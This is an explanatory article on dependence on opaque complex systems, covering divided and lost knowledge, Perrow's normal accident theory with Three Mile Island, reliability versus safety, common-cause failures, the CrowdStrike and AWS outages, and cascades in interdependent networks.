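# Technological dependence as a safety risk: relying on systems that no one person understands

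## What does it mean to rely on a system that no one person understands?

Technological dependence is reliance on a technical system whose loss would cause serious harm before a substitute could take over. People in industrial societies depend on power grids, piped water, telecommunications, air traffic control and satellites. Governments call such systems critical infrastructure because most other services depend on them. No one person fully understands any of them. This is not new or obviously alarming, and some writers have considered it one of the great strengths of modern life. Whether it is dangerous depends on what kind of understanding is missing and what people can use instead when a system fails.

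How much people depend on a system has less to do with how often they use it than with what happens when they lose it. Tap water is an example. A water company takes water from a river, treats it and pumps it up to a tank on high ground, and gravity carries it down to the houses. People survive only a few days without water, and few homes store much, so a household on this supply depends on it. If the household also had a working well in the garden, it would depend on the supply only slightly, even if it still used the tap every day.

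Opacity is the degree to which the people who build, run or use a system cannot explain or predict its behaviour. It differs from person to person. For example, someone who drinks tap water may know nothing about how the water company doses chlorine, and the chemist who sets the dose may be just as unfamiliar with the software that controls the pumps.

A system is fragile if it tends to lose far more of its function than the size of the initial fault would suggest. For example, a city's water supply is fragile if the failure of one cheap sensor shuts down every pump. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during a disturbance and to restore the rest afterwards. A water tank on a hill provides some resilience because it keeps the taps running for hours after the pumps stop.

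Dependence and opacity can occur separately. A town may depend heavily on a stone bridge that carries its only road out, even though the bridge is easy to understand. The matching software of a dating site may baffle its own programmers, but losing it would not deprive anyone of a basic need such as water.

### Four ways of not understanding

The phrase "no one understands it" covers at least four different situations.

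One way to rely on a system that no one person understands is to divide the knowledge among several people. A water company's chemists, hydraulic engineers, electricians and programmers each understand a part of the system, and together they could explain anything it does.

Another is lost knowledge. Somebody once understood the thing and has since retired or died, leaving too little in writing. Old software is the usual case: the program still runs, its authors have gone, and the present staff know mainly which parts not to touch. (Craft skills can disappear in the same way.)

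Another form is unexplored interaction, where every part has an expert and a complete manual, but the parts together do something that no person or team has worked out. This is hard to avoid because the parts can combine in so many ways. A panel of thirty on-off switches has 2 to the power of 30 possible settings, which is more than a billion, and a real control system has many more than thirty things that can vary. Putting the specialists in one room does not help straight away, because none of them knows how the parts interact.

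An ordinary program consists of instructions that a person could read and follow, even though AI systems now write a growing share of them. The behaviour of a trained AI model comes instead from numbers, often many billions of them, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the model's outputs scored well. The developers know the procedure and can inspect every number, but they cannot fully explain why those numbers produce a particular answer. No earlier expert had the explanation either, so researchers cannot recover it from old files and have to study the finished model, rather as biologists study an organism.

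A single water company might well have all four on its premises.

### The idea from Forster to Arbesman

The fear appeared early in fiction. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a cell where buttons summon food, music, a bath or a bed. The engineers who built the Machine left full directions, but their successors each mastered only a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until nobody alive "understood the monster as a whole".

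The lack of a fallback contributes at least as much to the deaths of Forster's characters as their ignorance does. A fallback is a slower or simpler way of managing when the main system is down. The characters lose theirs years before the collapse, when their rulers abolish the respirators people believe they need to breathe on the surface, because hardly anyone sees a reason to go there. All repairs go through a single Mending Apparatus, which eventually needs mending itself. The early defects, such as stinking bath water and odd sighs in the music, are mild enough that people get used to them. Then the beds fail to appear and the air turns foul, and by the end crowds in the tunnels are yelling for respirators. The heroine's door still opens, because it hangs on a simple hinge with no connection to the central power station. As a short story, this is not evidence of how real systems fail.

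The economist Friedrich Hayek drew an optimistic conclusion from much the same observation. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy runs on is "not given to anyone in its totality". It is scattered among people who know which machine is idle or which ship has room to spare, and no planning board could collect it, since much of it concerns passing local circumstances that statistics leave out. He argued that prices let people coordinate without sharing all this knowledge. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, its users economise, and other people bring in substitutes and then substitutes for the substitutes, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarce. Hayek approvingly quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances as people become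 able to do more important things without thinking about them.

*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) makes a similar case about a more ordinary object, a pencil, which narrates the essay. Its cedar comes from California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon, its clay from Mississippi and the pumice in its eraser from Italy. Leonard Read, who had founded an organisation that promotes free markets, argued that no one on earth knows how to make the whole pencil. The president of the pencil company contributes only a small part of the know-how, as the graphite miner does, and no "master mind" directs them. American factories nevertheless made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

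The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe something one has no means of checking. If B has good reasons to think that A investigated a question properly, then B has good reasons to accept A's conclusion, even if B could never follow the evidence. Hardwig argued that anyone who denies this has to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of what is known.

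Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and 40 physicists and technicians needed about 60 more to analyse roughly a third of the results. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. The experimentalists could not have revised the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Hardwig left readers to decide whether a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether only the community as a whole knows it.

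In 2016, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman made a stronger claim in his book *Overcomplicated*, arguing that many systems are now beyond the understanding of even the people who make them. Penguin Random House, which published the book, told readers that Apple's own engineers do not perfectly understand the iPhone's software. According to a review on the BINUS University website, Arbesman gives three main causes: accretion, in which engineers build large systems on top of older, smaller ones and keep the old code; interconnection; and edge cases, which are rare situations that need special treatment. Accretion can easily lead to lost knowledge, while interconnection and edge cases add to the interactions that no one has explored.

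Alexander (2016) contrasts two failures in *The Rise of the Kluges*, a book review for the Wall Street Journal. A kluge is an ugly patchwork that happens to work. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a committee of experts traced the disaster to rubber seals that had lost their flexibility in the cold. According to the review, no such simple explanation emerged two decades later, when Toyota cars accelerated against their drivers' will. The contrast is probably too neat, because American road-safety regulators did name causes in 2011. They blamed pedals that stuck or were trapped by floor mats, although critics of Toyota's software remained unconvinced. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a failure is beyond explanation or people merely disagree about the explanation.

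### How far people overrate their own understanding

People are poor judges of how much of this knowledge is their own. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, among them a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items. They then answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's account of it, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

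Participants claimed more understanding before trying to explain than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, a pattern that general overconfidence would not produce.

The effect has held up reasonably well. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) tested for it in two studies of children between kindergarten and fourth grade, and later researchers have reported it in expert adults as well as novices. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain one phenomenon also exposed the illusion of understanding unrelated ones.

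A shallow grasp of zippers does little harm. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) explains that people get by with sketchy theories by judging who knows what and relying on those people. This works as long as somebody has the deeper knowledge. These experiments did not test whether the same illusion of understanding leads families to store too little water, or managers to assume that someone understands the control software, though both seem plausible. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, conjectures that search engines and AI will enlarge the illusion because people mistake what they can easily look up for what they already know.

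### Is divided knowledge dangerous in itself?

The Daily Beast's *Tech's Not Our God or Our Devil* describes the scholar Thomas Homer-Dixon's 1977 visit to a particle accelerator in Strasbourg. He asked whether anyone there understood the complexity of the entire machine, and a scientist replied that "no one understands this machine completely". That sounds ominous, but the same was true of Hardwig's 99 physicists, and their experiment worked. Safety depends on whether the staff could have explained the accelerator between them, which we can't tell from the reply.

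Hayek and Read have a good case here. Specialists understand their own part of a system better than any generalist could, and a society that used only machines one person could understand would have no power grid or modern hospitals. It would be poorer and, in most respects, less safe.

But their argument depends on the availability of substitutes as much as on the division of knowledge. Hayek wrote that goods keep flowing because of daily adjustments, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". A large factory can count on the market for roof tiles and stationery because many firms sell them. If every pencil factory closed tomorrow, people would write with pens. Neither writer asked what happens when there is no substitute, though Read lists the men who poured concrete for the dam that powers the cedar mill among the pencil's ancestors. A mill that loses one supplier of wax can find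 another, but it can hardly find another electricity grid the same day.

The harm from a failure depends largely on how long the repair takes and how long people can manage without the system. When knowledge is divided among specialists, the repair has to wait until someone finds the right ones and gets them talking to each other, which may take hours or days, but the necessary knowledge exists. When the knowledge has been lost, someone has to reconstruct it, perhaps by reading old code line by line, or replace the whole system. When the failure comes from an unexplored interaction between parts, each specialist may truthfully report that his own part is working while the whole system stays down, and finding the cause requires new research. The makers of a trained model can withdraw or retrain it, but if they do not know why it went wrong, they cannot be sure that they have removed the fault.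 In the last three cases, nobody can promise when the repair will be finished.

A good substitute prevents most of the harm when a system that nobody understands fails. If a payroll program breaks down, a clerk can pay everyone last month's wages again and correct the differences later. If the program runs a city's water pumps, there may be no other way to keep the tank from emptying. People can also be left without a substitute when a well-understood system fails, such as the only bridge out of town. Understanding a system shortens repairs and helps people prevent some failures, but it doesn't give them something to use in the meantime.

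Divided knowledge therefore looks fairly safe in itself, but it needs upkeep. Specialists retire one at a time, and without records and successors their share becomes lost knowledge, as in Forster's story. Hardwig conceded that experts can be mistaken, biased or dishonest, and that laypeople are badly placed to catch them, so much of the checking falls to the experts' peers. The risk is greater between specialities, because a company can employ an excellent expert for every component but nobody to find out how the components affect one another. This probably makes unexplored interaction the hardest gap to notice in advance, since each part has a competent owner and can pass every inspection until the system fails.

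## Why do complex systems fail in ways their operators did not expect?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory about unexplored interactions after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He started from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all go wrong now and then, so engineers add backups and alarms. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated. Perrow explained in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that the combination can defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators, and that in some systems it spreads before they can respond.

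Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident. He used "normal" to mean that the possibility comes with the design and nobody can remove it by trying harder, not that such accidents are frequent. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of the book, includes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Most accidents are what Perrow called component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow in a sequence that engineers expected. Better maintenance would usually have prevented them. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety events a year. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents and that 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents, which works out at between 15 and 30 a year. As far as the reviewer knew, none of these system accidents hurt anyone outside the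 plants.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. This is likely when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several subsystems, or when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect measurements. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another to save fuel. If the heat exchanger between them fails, it upsets both stages at once, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. An assembly line is much simpler, or "linear" in Perrow's terms. A breakdown in the middle stops the line, but it doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

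The second property is tight coupling, which means the system has no slack, so a change in one part affects the next before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, they must follow a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Any spare capacity or substitute has to be designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. If a university lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can take the course next year.

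Perrow charted the two properties, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Dams are near the top left corner because a failure in a dam is easy to understand but nobody can isolate it. The post office is near the bottom left. Universities are on the lower right because they are full of unexpected interactions that do little harm and sometimes a lot of good. Perrow put nuclear plants in the dangerous top right corner, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, its circuits affect one another within minutes, and its operators cannot look inside the core.

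He put the airways, which include air traffic control, near the middle. Controllers once worked with a more tightly coupled system, but narrow routes and rules that keep aircraft well apart loosened it, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The Three Mile Island reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. It passed this heat to the secondary circuit, where water turned to steam that drove a turbine.

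The Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979 began in the secondary circuit. According to Ohio University, perhaps a cup of water leaked from the seals of a purification system and probably caused a false signal, which stopped two pumps. The turbine shut down and heat began to build up in the core. Emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through because two valves had stayed closed since maintenance two days earlier. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves, and eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.

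Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to let water out, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators reasonably took it to mean that the valve had closed. They would usually have checked this against readings from the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were no longer reliable. All four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) happened within thirteen seconds.

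At Three Mile Island, the primary circuit was losing water through a relief valve that had stuck open. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the loss at about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, over a third of what the circuit held. High-pressure injection pumps came on to replace the water. The operators then cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the water level fell until much of the core was uncovered. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open.

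The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally contains water below and a cushion of steam above. If the tank fills completely, which engineers call "going solid", the cushion disappears and shock waves in the plumbing can break pipes. The level in the tank was rising, but nobody in the room realised that water in the core was boiling and that the steam was making the reading misleading. The reactor appeared from their instruments to have too much water, so the operators responded as their instructors had taught them.

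In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow examined the other supposed errors in the same way. Operators dismissed a spike in reactor pressure as an instrument fault on a day when instruments were malfunctioning. So many alarms were sounding that the staff had to turn some off. The computer printout fell an hour and a half behind. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived in the control room worked out what was wrong and prevented a complete meltdown, but over half of the core still melted.

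Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post, quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the nuclear regulator, came closer to Perrow's view, attributing the human errors to poor equipment design, information presentation, procedures and training.

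Perrow's further claim, that nobody could have prevented the accident, is harder to accept, because at least two people had understood the interaction beforehand. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the injection in the same way. The core survived because that reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, the manufacturer, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants, but it got lost between departments. An engineer at another utility had separately described almost exactly what would happen at Three Mile Island, and his report had reached both the regulator and the manufacturer. It seems the knowledge existed but was divided and never reached the control room.

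Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and the manufacturer's staff had other safety matters that seemed more urgent. This explains why the warning got lost, though it doesn't show that the loss was inevitable. His better point was that operators would have had to recognise which kind of accident they were in before they could use the memo. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told plants to keep the injection running. When operators at another plant did so a few months later, it proved dangerous, and the industry changed the instructions back towards the old ones.

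Training could not have covered every case either. Operators practised for accidents with one main cause, and they testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. As with the panel of thirty switches, there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to rehearse.

### Safeguards that add to the danger

The misleading light was itself a safety improvement. The plant's owners had installed it after the relief valve failed on an earlier occasion, and they chose a cheap version that reported the signal instead of the position of the valve. Perrow thought this was typical, and argued that the complexity added by safety features makes normal accidents more likely. He also cited the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, added as a safety device, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, so that part of the core melted. (He classed this as a component failure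 accident, but the device did cause it.)

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, extended the argument to redundancy, the use of duplicates in case one part fails. In a 1996 paper he argued that redundancy may do more harm than good, partly because duplicates can share a flaw and the equipment that links them can fail too. Suppose that a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. Two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a shared flaw also disables every pump once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of having no working pump rises to about 11 in 10,000, and adding a third pump only reduces it to about 10. If the switching equipment added with the third pump disables all three twice in 10,000 attempts, the plant is less safe than it was with two.

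Shared flaws of this kind are called common causes, and they can be ordinary mistakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly fitted oil plugs. Redundancy can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger had a second set of rubber seals behind the first, which helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe, but both sets failed.

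Dulac and his co-authors, who are engineers, accept all of this but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he considered only redundancy as a remedy, and that better remedies often make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that they fit together only the correct way. They can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause, as a shipbuilder provides lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

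This is a strong reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it is a little unfair to Perrow, who did recommend redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled. For example, he pointed out that there was no engineering reason to put spent fuel pools on top of reactors. He doubted that owners would give up the efficiency that complexity and tight coupling bring, and he wanted society to abandon some systems, including nuclear power, if their owners did not give it up.

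### Who should decide in an emergency?

Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need conflicting forms of control. Tight coupling requires central command, since events move fast and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complexity also requires local discretion, because only the operators closest to the trouble can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small faults. He doubted that an organisation could provide both, and found that most risky systems were too centralised.

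Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, believed that some organisations did very hazardous work with very few accidents. They called these high reliability organisations, and studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. Carriers follow the navy's chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a co-author later listed five habits of such organisations: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to the people with the most experience of a problem.

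The most thorough criticism of this work is *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues. They noticed that a sailor can only use his discretion to wave an aircraft off, which is almost always safe because the sky around a carrier is fairly empty. The same decision is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Local discretion therefore works best when there is a safe option that anyone can choose without knowing the state of the whole system. Operators at Three Mile Island had no such option, because injecting more water risked bursting pipes and injecting less risked uncovering the core.

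The engineers also doubted that the organisations were good counterexamples to Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft apart. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. Perrow would define these systems as loosely coupled, so their good safety records support him if anything. The organisations also used stable technology that their staff understood almost completely, and safety was either their purpose or easy to put first. NASA, by contrast, put schedule pressure on its shuttle employees before the loss of Columbia, giving them a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline.

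The researchers also studied only organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Even the good records are questionable, because landing on an aircraft carrier has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. The five habits are probably worth copying, but this evidence does not show that they would make a complex, tightly coupled plant safe.

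### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues thought that both schools made the mistake of treating safety as a matter of preventing failures. In engineering, a component is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other. A chemical plant may make its product without interruption while poisoning the neighbours, and a plant that never operates is safe but produces nothing.

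A complex system can fail even when every part works correctly, as NASA's Mars Polar Lander did. As the spacecraft descended towards Mars, its legs unfolded and produced a brief spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. More reliable parts would not have prevented this, and a duplicate computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in the sense that they followed their training.

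Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, so the lander accident falls outside his definition. It still fits the spirit of his theory very well, because it came from an unexplored interaction between unbroken parts.

The engineers' alternative is to treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Leveson's version is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Analysts identify the conditions that must always hold, rather than tracing a chain of failures. They then ask who or what is responsible for maintaining each condition, and whether that person or device gets the information needed to do so. For a reactor, one condition is that water covers the core. An analyst who asked how the operators would know this would have discovered that there was no gauge. The method is practical and less gloomy than Perrow's, but it still relies on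 people thinking of the right conditions in advance. A new gauge could also create other problems, which made one of the manufacturer's officials reluctant to add it.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Calling an accident inevitable gives little information about how soon to expect it. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. If the annual chance is 1 in a million, it is about 0.1 per cent. An accident is "inevitable" in both cases if the plant runs for long enough, but only the first case would worry most people.

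In his 1981 article, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island. He expected about sixteen more in the next five years, a rate of one for every 25 years of reactor operation. It is hard to say whether this forecast failed. No American power reactor melted down in those five years, but his count included near accidents, and he gave no rule for recognising one.

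The chart has a similar weakness, which Perrow admitted in a footnote. He may have placed some systems partly by their accident records, for example by inferring that air traffic control must be loosely coupled because it causes few accidents. Leveson and her colleagues added that the chart matches real accident rates poorly. Mining is dangerous although Perrow considered it linear, while airliners and nuclear weapons are in the chart's dangerous corner but have good records. This objection is only partly fair, because Perrow was predicting system accidents, and most mining deaths come from ordinary ones. But testing his prediction then depends on how people classify accidents afterwards, and they disagree. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) reported that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger had borne Perrow out perfectly. Perrow said that none of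 them was a system accident, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

A fair test of Perrow's theory would score many plants for complexity and coupling before counting their accidents. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker attempted something like this for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow thought their results supported his theory. That is encouraging, but the study covers only one industry, and Perrow was not a neutral judge of his own theory.

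Catastrophes are much rarer than accidents, since they also need bad luck with things like the wind and the number of people nearby. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people by Perrow's figures. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, and none had comparable results.

Many people feared that computers unable to handle the date change in 2000 would fail together. Some systems did fail, including cash machines and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated. Programmers had spent years on repairs, which may partly explain this, but the outcome still made Perrow somewhat more optimistic about large networks. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory best fits single systems, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, which may be only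 loosely connected to one another.

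## How does a small fault spread into a large failure?

Perrow's theory explains why faults inside one plant combine, but gives little idea of how large the resulting failure will be. Engineers and physicists have studied that question with fairly simple mathematics. A fault can stop everything that depends on the broken part, or disable the backups along with the original. It can also pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other, or push extra work onto parts that were already heavily loaded.

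### When every part has to work

In engineering, a series system is one that fails if any of its parts fails. The chance that it works is the product of each part's chance of working. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* therefore gives the chance of failure as 1 minus the product of (1 − F) for every part, where F is that part's own chance of failing.

Suppose each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and the system fails if any part does. With 100 parts, the chance that they all work is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, so the system fails on about 9.5 per cent of days. With 1,000 parts, it fails on about 63 per cent of days. To bring that down to 1 per cent, engineers would have to make every part about a hundred times more reliable.

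In Manheim's farming example, the old family farm needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips, an internet connection and software on remote servers. If a dairy farm loses the software that tracks its supplies, the staff may not know what feed to order. The neighbours may well use the same software and so be unable to help.

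The formula overstates how often most real systems fail because it treats every part as essential, while a farm, for example, can do without most of its equipment for a day. It also assumes that parts fail independently. If the 1,000 parts always failed together, the system would stop on only 0.1 per cent of days.

The obvious remedy is to give every part a spare. If parts and spares fail independently, both members of a pair fail on the same day once in a million days, and a system of 1,000 pairs stops on about 0.1 per cent of days instead of 63 per cent.

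### When the backups share a flaw

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the parts fail independently. The nuclear industry led the study of common-cause failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the method that engineers probably use most, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It uses a single number, beta, for the share of a part's failures that also disable its duplicates.

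If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and beta is 10 per cent, both fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Adding eight more pumps of the same kind would leave the chance of all ten failing at about 1 in 1,000, whereas ten independent pumps would all fail only once in 100 billion billion attempts.

With the same beta, the system of 1,000 pairs stops on about 9.6 per cent of days, roughly as often as a system of 100 parts with no spares.

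Beta is hard to measure. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an international safety standard that estimates it with a checklist of 37 questions, such as whether the duplicates are physically separate. The answers give a beta between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the computers that act on their readings. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. In their formula for two duplicates, testing twice as often cuts the risk from separate faults to a quarter but the risk from shared faults only to a half.

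Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from whatever makes several parts susceptible to it, such as the same design, maintenance staff, location or software. Copies of a program are identical, so an input that crashes one will normally crash the others, as happened in 2023 to Britain's air traffic control system and its backup.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure of this kind on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new methods of attack, so that customers are protected without waiting for a new version. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one kind of file listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values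 to compare with them.

Nobody noticed the fault for almost five months because the test files and the first few real ones had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up a 21st value. The file of 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved the file because it also assumed that there would be 21 values. Falcon then read past the end of its list, which had no 21st value, and Windows crashed.

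CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024), but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers who could not reach their banks or healthcare providers.

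Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for manual repairs and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

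Each computer crashed because it had the file, regardless of what happened to the others, so this was not a cascade, at least among the computers themselves. A hospital whose spare computer also ran Falcon on Windows could have lost both computers, while a Mac or Linux spare would have kept working. Using different kinds of equipment therefore reduces beta, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

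An easier precaution is to release changes in stages. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of Falcon, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It applied neither precaution to the small files until after the crash. A staged release would probably have revealed the error after far fewer crashes.

### An outage that outlasted its cause

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, began with a similarly small error in October 2025 and then spread. The error was in DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a service's name into a network address. AWS uses two kinds of program to update the DNS entries for its database service, DynamoDB. A "planner" decides which addresses each entry should contain, and an "enactor" makes the change. Three enactors work independently in separate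 locations so that updates can continue if one fails.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two enactors interfered with each other. One checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it ran unusually slowly, and the plan was badly out of date by the time it reached the main entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia. Meanwhile, a second enactor had installed the latest plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow enactor overwrote the latest plan with its old one, and the second enactor then deleted that old plan, leaving the entry empty. None of the enactors could repair it automatically.

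This happened at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted until 2:20 pm. Most of the outage therefore came after they had fixed the original fault.

One reason was a backlog of lease renewals. A management program has to renew a kind of lease on every physical server before AWS can start new virtual machines on it, and these renewals need DynamoDB. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB recovered. The program tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am the engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting the management program on selected machines, and the leases were back about an hour later.

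New virtual machines still had to wait for their network settings because of a separate backlog. Automatic health checks tested some machines too early and then took working equipment out of service. This continued until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

Heise's *AWS Outage* reported that the failure spread beyond Amazon and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours. However, virtual machines already running when the fault began stayed healthy throughout. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those, although the copies fell out of sync with the data in Virginia.

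CrowdStrike's failure reached its full size almost immediately because one file directly affected every computer. The AWS failure spread as a cascade, in which each failure created the conditions for another. Once the later failures in a cascade can continue on their own, fixing the first fault no longer ends it.

### When two networks need each other

Some networks depend on each other. For example, a telephone exchange needs electricity, and the power station that supplies it may rely on the exchange for its instructions. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2010, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out how this mutual dependence affects the chance of collapse.

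Their model has two networks of points, called nodes, with random links within each network. Every node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. A node also fails if it is cut off from its network's core, the large connected group that remains when smaller groups break away. The model starts by removing some nodes at random from one network. Their partners fail, which cuts other nodes off from the core. Those nodes then fail, as do their partners, and so on until no more nodes fail.

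The threshold depends on the average number of links per node. A single random network keeps a core as long as the surviving fraction of its nodes is above 1 divided by that average. For two networks that depend on each other, the fraction must stay above 2.4554 divided by the average. With an average of four links per node, a single network loses its core only after 75 per cent of its nodes fail, while the pair loses it after about 39 per cent fail.

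The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas the core of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases. At the threshold, the pair's core still contains about 31 per cent of the original nodes, and with slightly more damage it contains none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later research, describes the same contrast.

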